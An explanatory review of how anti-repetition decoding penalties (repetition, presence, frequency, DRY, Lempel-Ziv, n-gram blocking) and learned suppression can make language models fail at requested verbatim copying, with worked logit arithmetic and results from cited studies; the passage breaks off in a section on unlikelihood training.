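# Trained aversion to repetition as a hidden cause of failed verbatim copying in language models

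## Accidental loops and requested repetition

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models sometimes repeat themselves when nobody asked them to, and developers have spent years suppressing this fault. But some users ask for repetition. For example, a teacher making a worksheet might ask for the sentence "I will not talk in class" fifty times, one per line. The correct answer is fifty identical lines and nothing else.

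An answer to a request for fifty identical lines can fail in several ways. The wording may drift, so that line nine reads "I won't talk during class". The answer may give three lines, an ellipsis and a note that the sentence continues to fifty. It may stop at line thirty-one (truncation) or continue to line sixty-four (an overrun). Exact match counts all of these as failures because it accepts an output only if every character agrees with the target. Other scores give partial credit. In *MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual test of instruction following, one instruction is to use a phrase a set number of times, and an answer that is off by one still earns 0.8 of a point.

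Models may fail to copy text verbatim because the measures against accidental repetition also work against requested repetition. Alternatively, they may copy badly for other reasons, such as losing their place in a long text.

### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The program exponentiates the logits and rescales the results into probabilities that sum to one. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after two adjustments. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and top-p or nucleus sampling discards all but the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least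 p.

The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. The copy margin is the logit of the correct next token of a copy minus that of its strongest rival. With a margin of 4, the correct token is about 55 times as probable as the rival, because e⁴ is about 55. If something lowers the correct token's logit by more than 4 without changing the rival's, the rival becomes more probable and greedy decoding departs from the source. One wrong token is enough to make the copy inexact, and under sampling a smaller reduction can cause one because it increases the rival's chance of being chosen.

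The logits depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining fits the weights to a very large amount of text. Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions. It uses example answers, judgements about which of two answers is better (preference tuning), and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. Pressure against repetition can therefore come from the weights or be applied when a token is picked.

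### Degenerate repetition

Degenerate repetition occurs when a model falls into a loop nobody asked for. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) brought it wide attention in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter OpenAI model, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced such endings in 73.66% of cases, and beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and returns the most probable, in 28.94%. The rate was 0.36% for nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, and 0.28% for human text.

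Holtzman and colleagues found that human text is on average much less probable, token by token, than the text beam search returns. This was surprising, because a good model should give the best text the highest probability. They conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious. They studied open-ended writing such as stories, and noted that repetition causes less trouble in tasks like translation, where the input largely determines the output. In copying a document, the input determines the output completely. Much of the work on loops started from open-ended writing, where a repeated sentence is nearly always a mistake.

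In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) helped explain why a loop keeps going. They fed a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. By the second copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the first. The probability then rose almost without interruption until it levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, though the probability rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with. They call this effect self-reinforcement.

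Newer models behave the same way. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, repeated sentences up to 200 times in eleven open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. By the end, the median log-odds of continuing the loop were between 6 and 18, depending on the model. Log-odds of 6 correspond to a probability of about 99.75%. Top-p sampling with p at 0.9 excludes every other token once one token's probability reaches 0.9, so chance can no longer end the loop. Half of the sentences reached that state at every token after 5 to 71 repetitions.

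Self-reinforcement should help a model write the teacher's fifty lines, because each finished line makes an identical next line more probable. If nothing else interfered, the likely failure would be writing too many lines. Wording that starts to drift at line nine runs against this tendency, so it must have another cause. An ellipsis after line three is more ambiguous, since human writers also abbreviate and the model may be copying them.

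### How common loops still are

In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues observed that loops had become rare in chat models such as ChatGPT, and attributed this partly to training data. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on a set of instructions and answers containing little repetition, the share of duplicate two-token runs in its output fell from 47.79% to 15.08%. After fine-tuning on a more repetitive set, it was 54.10%. Other researchers look for the cause in the trained network's copying circuits. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), the two accounts remain unreconciled because the causal experiments cover only a few models, all trained with the same recipe.

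Loops then returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured these loops on competition mathematics and found that they mostly disappear at higher temperatures. Long lists can also trigger loops. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked the smallest of four Gemma 4 models for the 88 constellations and got 47 mostly correct entries followed by "Volans" 41 times. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, used a broader mix of prompts, sampling ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three models. The studies define a loop differently, so the rates below show only orders of magnitude.

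| Study | Models | Task and settings | Answers that loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distillations of Qwen, 1.5B and 32B | Competition mathematics, low temperature | 76% and 37% |
| Pipis and colleagues | OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher, QwQ-32B | Competition mathematics, low temperature | 30% and 4% |
| Chen and Wang | Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B | Structured output such as tables and logs, recommended settings | 21% and 16% |
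| Chen and Wang | Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B | Prose, recommended settings | 0% and 7% |
| Lazaridis and colleagues | Four Gemma 4 models | Long factual lists, temperature 0.7 | 12% (46 of 384) |
| De Negri and colleagues | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Mathematics, code, instructions and medicine, temperature 0.7 | A few percent |

All of these models have downloadable weights, and most are small. Larger models are less prone to loops but still produce them. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) found verbatim loops in compressed versions of models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. There is less evidence about the leading commercial systems. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) states that frontier chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, but it also reports loops from frontier models inside the code editor Cursor.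 Developers are still concerned about loops. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a training stage against "doom loops" that all six models went through, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

Accidental loops are uncommon in ordinary prose but fairly common in lists, records and tables. Correct answers in those formats also contain a lot of repetition.

### Requested repetition

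Repetition is requested when the user's instruction requires it. A reader cannot tell requested repetition from degenerate repetition by the output alone. Pipis and colleagues label an answer as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurs at least 20 times. Fifty correct lines of "I will not talk in class" meet that definition, since a run of 30 tokens covers about four lines and recurs more than forty times. To account for this, De Negri and colleagues had another model label each answer after reading it with its prompt, then checked the labels of their test answers by hand.

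Without such a check, results are hard to interpret. Weidmann and colleagues tested a decoding rule called DRY, which lowers the logit of any token that would extend a run of text already in the context. They report that DRY reduces "spurious extension" on prompts that ask for exact copying. But their measure counts the steps at which the output continues an earlier run, and nearly every step of a correct copy does this. A lower count could therefore mean fewer loops or worse copying.

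Requested repetition comes in two forms. The user may want an exact copy of text in the prompt, such as a contract or a configuration file, or may want words repeated within the output, such as the same line fifty times or the chorus of a song. A penalty that counts only generated tokens affects a copied contract about as much as any other text of that length, but in fifty identical lines the count of every token climbs to fifty. A penalty that also counts the prompt works against a copy from its first word. The two forms also require different skills, since the model must keep its place in a long copy and keep count when repeating a line. Many real requests combine both forms, as when a user pastes in a legal notice and wants it at the foot of every record.

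### Unwilling, prevented or unable

The same bad answer can have three causes. A model is unable to comply if its weights cannot produce the right text under any settings. It is prevented from complying if its weights give the right token the highest probability but something outside them, such as a penalty or a length limit, overrides the choice. It is "unwilling" if its weights can produce the literal text but training has made something else, such as an abbreviation, more probable. "Unwilling" here refers only to these probabilities and does not imply that the model has wishes.

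Chen and Wang showed that DRY can prevent models from repeating text on request. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to copy a given sentence five or eight times. At default settings, both models succeeded every time, ignoring differences in spacing. With DRY switched on, the success rate fell to 22% for Llama and zero for Qwen. Because the weights had not changed, these failures were not due to a lack of ability.

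Models become unable to copy a text accurately when it is long enough. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models had to pass a sequence of items unchanged to an external tool. One copied perfectly up to 420 items and then began to drop whole blocks, leaving its copies 50 to 200 items short. Another copied perfectly up to 448 items and then duplicated content. A user would see a copy that is too short or too long, as they would if a penalty on repetition had caused the failure.

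Models can also make counting errors that are separate from an aversion to repetition. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small models how often a word occurs in a list. The correct number was recoverable from the models' internal activations, but a late component overwrote it with a fixed wrong answer. Because the models counted existing words rather than writing a given number of them, this finding is only a possible reason for a wrong number of lines.

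Unwillingness is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires showing that the same model can produce the same text. It is also the strict meaning of "trained aversion". The term has a precedent in Xu and colleagues, who describe their remedy for loops as teaching the model to be "averse" to repeated sentences.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that measures against repetition are a hidden cause of failed copies rests on four premises.

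1. Developers push models away from repetition. They do this with penalties during generation, with training objectives that make repeated text less probable, and with preference data. The premise says more than that newer models loop less. If fewer repeats in the training data are enough to reduce loops, as Li and colleagues suggest, a model may loop rarely and still have no tendency to resist a repetition the user has asked for.

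2. The push takes no account of the request. For most penalties this follows from their construction, because the calculation uses the tokens and ignores what the instruction means. Ginart and colleagues list a request to repeat the letter "a" 100 times among the cases their own penalty may harm. For training the premise is less secure. The request is part of the text from which the model predicts, so training could in principle teach it when repetition is right. Xu and colleagues hoped for something similar when they mixed artificial loops with ordinary prose, in which names and set phrases recur for good reason.

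3. The push is strong enough to change the output. To alter a greedy copy it has to exceed the copy margin at some token. Self-reinforcement generally widens that margin with each repetition, so a constant push should do most of its damage in the first few lines. A push that grows with every repetition may take effect only later. The position of the first error is therefore a clue to its cause.

4. The user cannot see it. Someone using a chatbot usually sees neither the penalty settings nor the logits, and a failed copy looks like carelessness. Even the failure can escape notice. When Chen and Wang required a fixed note in every record of a table or file, DRY brought the score to zero, and extra spaces turned up in the later copies, which broke the match and so avoided the penalty. A reader would probably miss them, while exact match would not. People who run an open model themselves can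 inspect the settings and switch a penalty off. For them only an effect inside the weights is really hidden.

The argument requires all its premises to hold for the same model and the same failure. A repetition penalty in one system doesn't explain a miscopied contract in another. If a model still fails to copy a text with every penalty off, the remaining explanations are an aversion to repetition in its weights or an inability to copy the text.

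## Penalties applied while text is generated

The software that runs a language model can change the model's logits before picking a token, and several widely used measures against loops work this way. They require no training, so an operator can add or remove them by changing a setting. They differ in which earlier text they search and in what counts as a repeat, and these details determine which copies fail and at which token. In the formulas below, z is a token's logit before the penalty and z′ is its logit after it.

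### The repetition penalty

Keskar and colleagues introduced the repetition penalty in 2019. Their formula, as Huang, Nguyen and colleagues reprint it in *RAP* (2025), divides the logit of each token generated so far by a factor r. Dividing a negative logit by a number above 1 would raise it, so current software multiplies in that case. Staruch and Graliński (2026), in *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, give this version for tokens that have already appeared:

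- z′ = z / r when z is above 0
- z′ = z × r when z is 0 or below

Setting r to 1 turns the penalty off. Values above 1 discourage repetition, and values below 1 encourage it. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the reference page for a popular software library, Keskar and colleagues suggested a value of about 1.2.

Suppose the next word of a source has a logit of 18, and a synonym that has not appeared yet has a logit of 16. The copy margin is 2, which makes the source word about seven times as probable as the synonym. A penalty of 1.1 lowers 18 to 16.4, and greedy decoding still picks the source word. A penalty of 1.2 lowers it to 15.0, and greedy decoding picks the synonym. If the synonym had also appeared earlier, the same penalty would lower the logits to 15.0 and 13.3, and greedy decoding would still pick the source word. The penalty therefore favours words from outside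 the source, so it typically causes paraphrasing errors.

The effect also depends on the absolute size of the logits, even though the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Logits of 18 and 16 give the same relative probability as 8 and 6. If the higher logit belongs to the repeated token, a penalty of 1.2 lowers 18 to 15, which is below 16, but lowers 8 to 6.7, which is still above 6. The same setting can therefore be harmless in one model and damaging in another, even when the correct token leads by the same margin in both.

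Which text the penalty covers matters as much as its strength. The 2019 formula penalizes only tokens the model has already generated, so a word in a copied contract is not penalized the first time the model writes it. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, also penalizes tokens in the prompt, and so does Hugging Face by default. Both therefore penalize every word of the contract from the start of the copy.

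Hugging Face offers an option to exclude the prompt from the repetition penalty, and its documentation shows the effect on DistilGPT-2, a very small model. The prompt is "I'm not going to". When a penalty of 1.1 covers both the prompt and the generated text, the model's next sentence begins "I'll just have to". When the prompt is excluded, it begins "I'm going to have to", which reuses the prompt's words. The library also contains a reversed penalty that raises the logits of prompt tokens, meant to keep summaries close to their source. This risks too much repetition, and in the documentation's example the model writes the same sentence twice.

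Hugging Face's version applies the penalty at most once per token, no matter how often the token has occurred. In the teacher's fifty lines, the penalty is no stronger in line fifty than in line two, so any copying errors it causes should appear early.

Staruch and Graliński measured the penalty's effect on grammar correction, which is close to copying because the model has to reproduce a sentence and change only its errors. They tested three models with 4 to 22 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and penalties from 0.90 to 1.10. Precision is the share of the model's edits that were right, and recall is the share of the needed edits that it made. The figures below are for two models fine-tuned for grammar correction, on an English benchmark.

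| Repetition penalty | EuroLLM-22B precision | EuroLLM-22B recall | Gemma2-9B precision | Gemma2-9B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 74.2% | 57.8% | 76.4% | 68.0% |
| 1.00 (off) | 72.9% | 69.7% | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| 1.05 | 57.3% | 72.7% | 68.1% | 74.2% |
| 1.10 | 30.3% | 67.3% | 57.2% | 74.0% |

Judging from the figures, EuroLLM made roughly six times as many wrong edits at a penalty of 1.10 as with no penalty. Many of the extra changes are paraphrases. At 1.05 one model replaced "in spite of" with "despite", and at 1.10 "the criminal life" became "the criminal lifestyle". In all 27 combinations of model, set-up and language in the main comparison, the best setting was below 1, which mildly rewards repetition. Settings were ranked by a score that gives precision more weight than recall.

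Gemma lost much less precision than EuroLLM at the same setting. Fine-tuned models were also more sensitive to the penalty than untuned ones, and Staruch and Graliński suspect that fine-tuning changes the size of the logits. These results probably overstate how much the penalty harms plain copying. Correcting a text involves considering alternatives to its wording, whereas an instruction to copy should give the original token a larger lead over the alternatives. However, the experiments only tested penalties up to 1.10, well below the 1.2 that Keskar and colleagues suggested.

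A strong repetition penalty can also cut an answer short. It lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, which makes an end-of-answer token that has not yet appeared more likely by comparison. Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) describe this effect in *Penalty Decoding*. In their tests with GPT-2 XL, greedy decoding produced 94 tokens on average without the penalty and 86 with it. In many chat formats, however, the same token also closes the user's turn, so a penalty that covers the prompt lowers its logit too and could make the answer run too long instead.

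To prevent overly short answers, Zhu and colleagues added a separate length penalty on the end marker. They also limited the repetition penalty to the most recent 100 tokens. With both changes, the average length returned to 94 tokens. The 100-token window could help with copying a long text from the prompt, because the source would lie outside it and the penalty would apply only to words the copy had used recently.

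### Presence and frequency penalties

The presence and frequency penalties subtract from the logit instead of dividing it. If the model has already generated a token c times, and c is at least 1, then

z′ = z − p − f × c

where p is the presence penalty and f the frequency penalty. Both are 0 by default in vLLM, which accepts values from −2 to 2. In vLLM both count only generated text. As Staruch and Graliński point out, they therefore cannot directly discourage copying from the prompt. They start to matter when the copy reuses its own words.

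The presence penalty is the milder of the two because it does not grow as a token recurs. At a setting of 1.5, it divides the odds of a used token against an unused one by about 4.5, whether the used token has appeared once or a hundred times.

The frequency penalty on a token grows without limit as the token repeats. If the fifty lines are copied with a frequency penalty of 0.5, and every token starts 10 logits ahead of its strongest unused alternative, each finished line reduces that lead by 0.5. The lead is gone after 20 lines, and by line 22 greedy decoding writes something else. Self-reinforcement only delays this. In Chen and Wang's experiments, the log-odds of continuing a loop levelled off at medians between 6 and 18, which a penalty of 0.5 cancels after 12 to 36 repeats. The unused alternatives include the end marker, so the list may also stop early.

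Long copies fail in a different way. If "the" occurs a hundred times in a contract, the penalty has lowered its logit by 50 by the end of the copy, and commas and full stops are penalized in the same way. Ginart and colleagues saw this in long chains of reasoning. With greedy decoding, a frequency penalty of 0.3, meant to prevent loops, caused a new kind of loop in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The model repeated one token until the penalty on it became too large, then moved on to another token and repeated that.

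A strong repetition penalty had a similar effect in the same study. At 1.5, the highest value Ginart and colleagues tried, up to 90% of QwQ-32B's answers to competition mathematics problems looped. They explain that high settings prevent the model from using common tokens it needs, such as spaces and full stops.

### Blocking repeated runs

No-repeat n-gram blocking sets a token's logit to minus infinity if that token would complete a run of n tokens that has already occurred, however large the copy margin is.

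With n at 4 and one token per word, the model can write "I will not" on the second identical line, but the block then rules out "talk". For most language models, Hugging Face also counts runs in the prompt, so if the teacher's request contains the sentence, even the first line fails at its fourth token. An exact copy of a contract in the prompt is also impossible, because the output can't repeat any four consecutive tokens from it. In its documentation, Hugging Face advises care with this setting because blocking two-token runs in an article about New York, for example, could allow the city's name to appear only once.

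vLLM has another safeguard, which leaves the logits alone and stops the answer. The operator sets a maximum pattern length and a number of repeats, and generation ends when a pattern reaches that number. The documentation gives three repeats as an example. With that setting and a pattern length that covers the whole line, the teacher would get about three lines of the fifty. This option is off by default.

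### DRY

DRY also looks for repeated runs, but it subtracts an amount that grows with the length of the run. At each step it finds the longest recent stretch of text that also occurs earlier in the context, and it lowers the logit of the token that followed the earlier occurrence. For a match of n tokens,

z′ = z − λ × β^(n − L), when n is at least L

where λ is a multiplier, β a base and L a threshold. Weidmann and colleagues used 0.8, 1.75 and 2 in their main tests. The penalty grows quickly at these values:

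| Tokens already matched | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits subtracted from the next token | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 13.1 | 23.0 | 70.4 |

A copy with a steady margin of 10 therefore fails after the seventh matched token. Raising the margin to 20, which makes the correct token almost 500 million times as probable as its rival, delays the failure by only one token.

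Sequence breakers limit the penalty by stopping the match at certain tokens, by default the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. DRY never penalises a breaker, and it restarts the count after each one. In the teacher's list, each newline resets the match, so the last word of the six-word line loses 4.3 logits at each repetition. A short line can be repeated fifty times if its margin is wide enough, but a line of fifteen tokens would lose more than 600 logits on its last token. The penalty can also grow large in ordinary prose, which contains long stretches with no breaker.

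Whether DRY penalizes copying also depends on how far back the source is. Weidmann and colleagues had DRY search only the last 1,024 tokens. When a model copies a document from the prompt, the matching passage is always at least the document's length back. With that setting, DRY would penalize copying a 300-token clause but not a 3,000-token contract, except for phrases that recur within the contract. Inability to copy, by contrast, gets worse with length.

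### The Lempel-Ziv penalty

Ginart and colleagues based their Lempel-Ziv (LZ) penalty on file compression. Programs such as gzip save space by replacing a repeated run with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. The LZ penalty estimates how many bits such a program would need to encode each possible next token, multiplies this number by a strength α, and adds the result to the token's logit. Tokens that continue a repeat need fewer bits than new ones, so they become less likely relative to them.

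A token absent from the last 512 tokens gets log₂ of the vocabulary size, about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000. A token that last occurred δ positions back, and does not continue a repeated run, gets log₂ δ. A token that continues a run can get a value as low as about −1. These values span about 18 bits, and Ginart and colleagues set α to 0.15, so the penalty can shift one token against another by at most 0.15 × 18, or 2.7 logits.

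This ceiling makes the LZ penalty much less disruptive to copying than DRY. Greedy decoding still picks any token with a margin above 2.7, however long the copy. Ginart and colleagues expect some harm when a user asks for repetition, but did not measure it. The calculation suggests that the harm would be limited to tokens with small margins and to sampling at high temperature.

Despite its limited strength, the LZ penalty almost eliminated accidental loops in QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on hard science questions and competition mathematics, without reducing their accuracy. With the best repetition penalty, up to about 4% of low-temperature answers still looped.

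The table below shows how much each penalty reduces the copy margin for the two forms of requested repetition when the strongest rival has not appeared before.

| Penalty and setting | Copying 300 tokens of prose from the prompt | Writing a six-token line fifty times |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty of 1.2, prompt included | One sixth of a positive logit, from the first token | The same |
| Presence penalty of 1.5 | 1.5, from a token's second use in the copy | 1.5, from the second line |
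| Frequency penalty of 0.5 | 0.5 for every earlier use in the copy | 24.5 in the last line |
| Four-token blocking, prompt included | Unlimited, from the fourth token | Unlimited, from the fourth token |
| DRY at 0.8, 1.75 and 2 | 23 at the ninth token of a run, then more | 4.3 at most |
| LZ penalty of 0.15 | 2.7 at most | 2.7 at most |

### Side effects in the DRY study

Weidmann and colleagues compared most of these penalties on the same prompts in August 2026. They wrote 240 prompts in nine groups and used 168 of them for testing. Some groups invited loops, for example through long dialogues. Three groups, with 20 prompts each, required repeated text: structured formats, refrains and labels, and exact copies. The main experiment used three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and answers of up to 256 tokens. A second experiment used compressed versions of Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B.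 The researchers also ran Llama-3-70B on three standard tests: MT-Bench for conversation, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8k for school mathematics.

The loop rate in the table is the share of generated tokens that extend a run of at least four tokens already in the context.

| Method | Loop rate, three small models | Loop rate, Llama-3-70B | MT-Bench (of 10) | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
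| No penalty | 0.124 | 0.088 | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Repetition penalty | 0.083 | 0.065 | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Presence penalty | 0.112 | 0.079 | – | – | – |
| Frequency penalty | 0.097 | – | – | – | – |
| No-repeat n-gram blocking | 0.043 | 0.035 | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 0.065 | 0.042 | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

A placebo tested whether DRY's effect came from matching runs of text. It disturbed randomly chosen tokens as often as DRY intervened, and the loop rate was 0.121, almost the same as with no penalty.

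The losses on the three tests show that the older penalties also harm tasks other than copying. N-gram blocking lowered Llama's score in school mathematics by almost 11 points. Solutions to these problems often have to restate numbers and phrases from the question. DRY caused no measurable loss, but these tests rarely require a long verbatim run, so good scores on them are weak evidence about copying.

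The loop rate does not show whether a copy succeeded either, since a perfect copy of a 200-token passage would have a rate of about 0.98. N-gram blocking has the lowest loop rate in the table, but it is the only method that rules out exact copies altogether. Its figures are also puzzling, because the listed setting of n = 4 should have brought the rate to zero. Weidmann and colleagues say their exact-copy prompts test "copy fidelity", but they report no exact-match score for them, so the study does not show how often DRY spoiled a copy.

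Human raters judged 600 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, with three raters per pair. On avoiding loops, they preferred DRY to no penalty in 48% of comparisons and no penalty in 7%, with the rest tied. On formatting, they preferred DRY to a repetition penalty of 1.15 by 64% to 8%. Some wrote that the repetition penalty "broke bulleted lists" or led to wrong speaker names. List markers and speaker names are requested repetition, so these comments are direct evidence that the penalty can disrupt repetition the user wants. The pairs came from the prompts that invited loops, the structured formats and a control group, and none came from the exact-copy prompts.

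In a further experiment, switching off DRY's sequence breakers on prompts for tables and dialogues lowered the loop rate slightly, from 0.053 to 0.041, but raised the share of steps at which DRY penalised a token that the format required from 1.2% to 28.4%. The breakers work because their designers knew in advance which tokens a table or dialogue has to repeat, but there is no list of the words that a contract or legal notice has to repeat.

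Weidmann and colleagues conclude that DRY is "safe to leave active by default in general-purpose chat deployments". Their data support this for conversation and reasoning. Chen and Wang's direct test is better evidence for requested repetition, and in that test DRY spoiled most of the copies. Whether DRY is safe to leave active matters in practice because several popular programs for running open models, such as llama.cpp, already include it.

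### How the choice of score affects the setting

Operators have to choose a strength for any of these penalties, but ordinary quality scores often don't account for repetition, so Huang and colleagues proposed one that does. They tested twelve open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, with repetition penalties from 1.0 to 1.3 for answering questions and from 1.0 to 1.1 for translation. Higher penalties generally reduced repetition and often reduced quality too, but the models differed widely. On one set of questions, Phi-3-mini's answers deteriorated sharply above 1.14, while Llama-3-8B's improved as the penalty rose.

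Their score, called repetition-aware performance or RAP, is

RAP = P × (1 − RR)³

where P is any ordinary quality score and RR is the share of the text that consists of immediate repeats. In their example, a model names Panama's two currencies correctly and then keeps repeating one of them. Its accuracy is 100%, but 37% of the text is repetition, so its RAP score is about 25%.

This is sensible for question answering. On one task, Phi-3-mini's best setting was 1.0 by the ordinary score and 1.1 by RAP. Moving from 1.0 to 1.1 removed almost 99% of the repetition and lowered quality by about 1%. But the formula doesn't account for what the user requested. By this definition, fifty correct lines of "I will not talk in class" are about 98% repetition, so a perfect answer would keep only about seven millionths of its score. An operator who relied on RAP for such requests would choose a setting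 that makes the model fail at them.

Weidmann and colleagues introduced a similar bias by tuning every method to minimise the loop rate, subject to a minimum level of variety in the output. Ginart and colleagues were more careful. They searched for repeated strings and also had GPT-4o judge each answer, instructing it not to count merely repetitive text as a loop. However, their test questions did not ask for repetition, so they did not measure how the penalties affect requests that do.

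### Values in current use

The repetition penalty seems to be becoming less common. vLLM leaves it off by default, and Staruch and Graliński note that GPT-4 and GPT-5 do not offer it as a setting. Alibaba recommends a value of 1.0, meaning no penalty, in every mode listed for the Qwen3.6 models, part of its Qwen family of open models. It recommends using the presence penalty instead, with a value that depends on the task. One Qwen3.6 model card gives 1.5 for answers without a reasoning phase and 0 for answers with one, including precise coding. Code often reuses the same names and brackets, which may explain the zero for coding.

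These recommendations vary even within the series. The card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 for general tasks with reasoning. The card once gave 1.5 in one section and 2.0 in another for the same mode, but Qwen made the two agree after a user pointed out the discrepancy. Some people get the penalty without choosing it, because Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, supplies Qwen3.6 with a presence penalty of 1.5 already set.

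A presence penalty of 1.5 is unlikely to spoil a confident copy. For answers without reasoning, Qwen also recommends a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. If the correct token has only one serious rival, these settings exclude the rival whenever the copy margin is above about 2.5 logits, even with the penalty. For general tasks with reasoning, the 35B-A3B card recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, which raises the required margin to about 4.4 logits. With those same settings but no penalty, it would be 2.9.

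Reasoning text also counts as generated text. If the model writes out the passage while reasoning, the penalty applies to every word of the final copy, including words that appear only once in the passage.

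## Training that makes repeated text less likely

Several kinds of training lower the probability of repeated text. Training changes the model's weights, so its effects remain under every generation setting, whereas an operator can switch off a penalty applied during generation. If the training signal treats loops and legitimate repeats alike, the model may learn to avoid both, and would then do worse when asked to repeat text. Training that penalizes only loops should be fairly safe for copying.

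Some suppression of repeats also develops without any measure against loops, because it helps a model predict ordinary text.

### Suppression learned from prediction alone

In pretraining, a model improves by giving more probability to the token that comes next. Words often recur within a text, so an earlier word is a natural guess for the next one, but the guess is often wrong. A model that gives earlier words too much probability can improve by learning to give them less.

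McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an attention head in GPT-2 Small that makes repeated tokens less likely. An attention head is a part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is making its prediction. When earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, this head attends strongly to the token's earlier occurrence and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers favour "love", and the head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

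The researchers first studied the head's weights and found that, for about 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token made that same token one of the ten whose logits fell most. They then removed everything the head does apart from this mechanism and ran the model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. The mechanism alone reproduced 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. In a sample of cases where the head improved the predictions most, 80% fitted the description. Because they chose cases in which the head helped, the 80% figure is weak evidence about cases in which copying would have been right.

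The head responds to a predicted repeat whether or not copying is appropriate, and a correct copy consists of predicted repeats. But pretraining text contains quotations, refrains and tables, and a head that suppressed those strongly would make the model's predictions worse. Training should therefore limit the suppression where copying is usually right. McDougall and colleagues do not explain when the suppression becomes active or how strong it is in different contexts, and predicting its effect on a copy would require knowing both. They measured its effect on web text and did not test explicit requests to copy, which GPT-2 Small could hardly have followed without instruction training.

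The logits of a finished model already include this suppression, so a copy's margin of 10 is what remains after any such head has acted. A head that lowers the correct token's logit by 2 makes the model less confident, but greedy decoding still produces the right token unless the margin without the head was below 2.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) examined when heads of this kind form in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. They used test sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs once. Early in training, the models gave the repeated name a higher probability. The 160-million-parameter model did worst at 2,000 steps into a run of 143,000, when it gave the right name the higher probability in only 31.7% of cases, although guessing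 would give 50%. Its prediction of ordinary text kept improving throughout this period.

The cause was that, at the low point, heads that copy the repeated name were already active while the head that later suppresses it was almost inactive. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the copying heads' output at that point with an average from sentences without a repeated name, the right name gained 0.3 to 0.8 logits on the wrong one in the three main models. In the smallest model, the suppressing head gave less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention at the low point, 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end of training. Transplanting the fully trained suppressing head's weights into the early models produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

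In the fully trained models, replacing the suppressing head's output with an average reduced the right name's lead by 1.6 to 2.7 logits. The presence penalty that Qwen recommends for some uses is 1.5, so a learned head can shift two logits relative to each other about as much as a common decoding penalty does. But the repeated name is always the wrong answer in this test, so suppressing it helps the model answer correctly. Dahiya and Blondin did not test requests to copy either, and the largest model in their detailed experiments has 1 billion parameters.

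Both studies show that a model can learn to suppress repetition from training on prediction alone, without any developer trying to discourage loops. Comparing a pretrained model with its post-trained version therefore measures only the aversion that post-training added. Neither study shows that suppression heads cause errors in requested copies.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, set out to remove loops by changing the training objective. In ordinary training, the loss at each position is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to the true next token x. Training lowers the loss and so raises that probability. Unlikelihood training adds a term for every token c in a set C of unwanted tokens:

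loss = −log p(x) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The added term is close to zero when an unwanted token is improbable, and it grows without limit as the token's probability approaches 1. The factor α scales this term. In the token-level version, C contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except the true next token.

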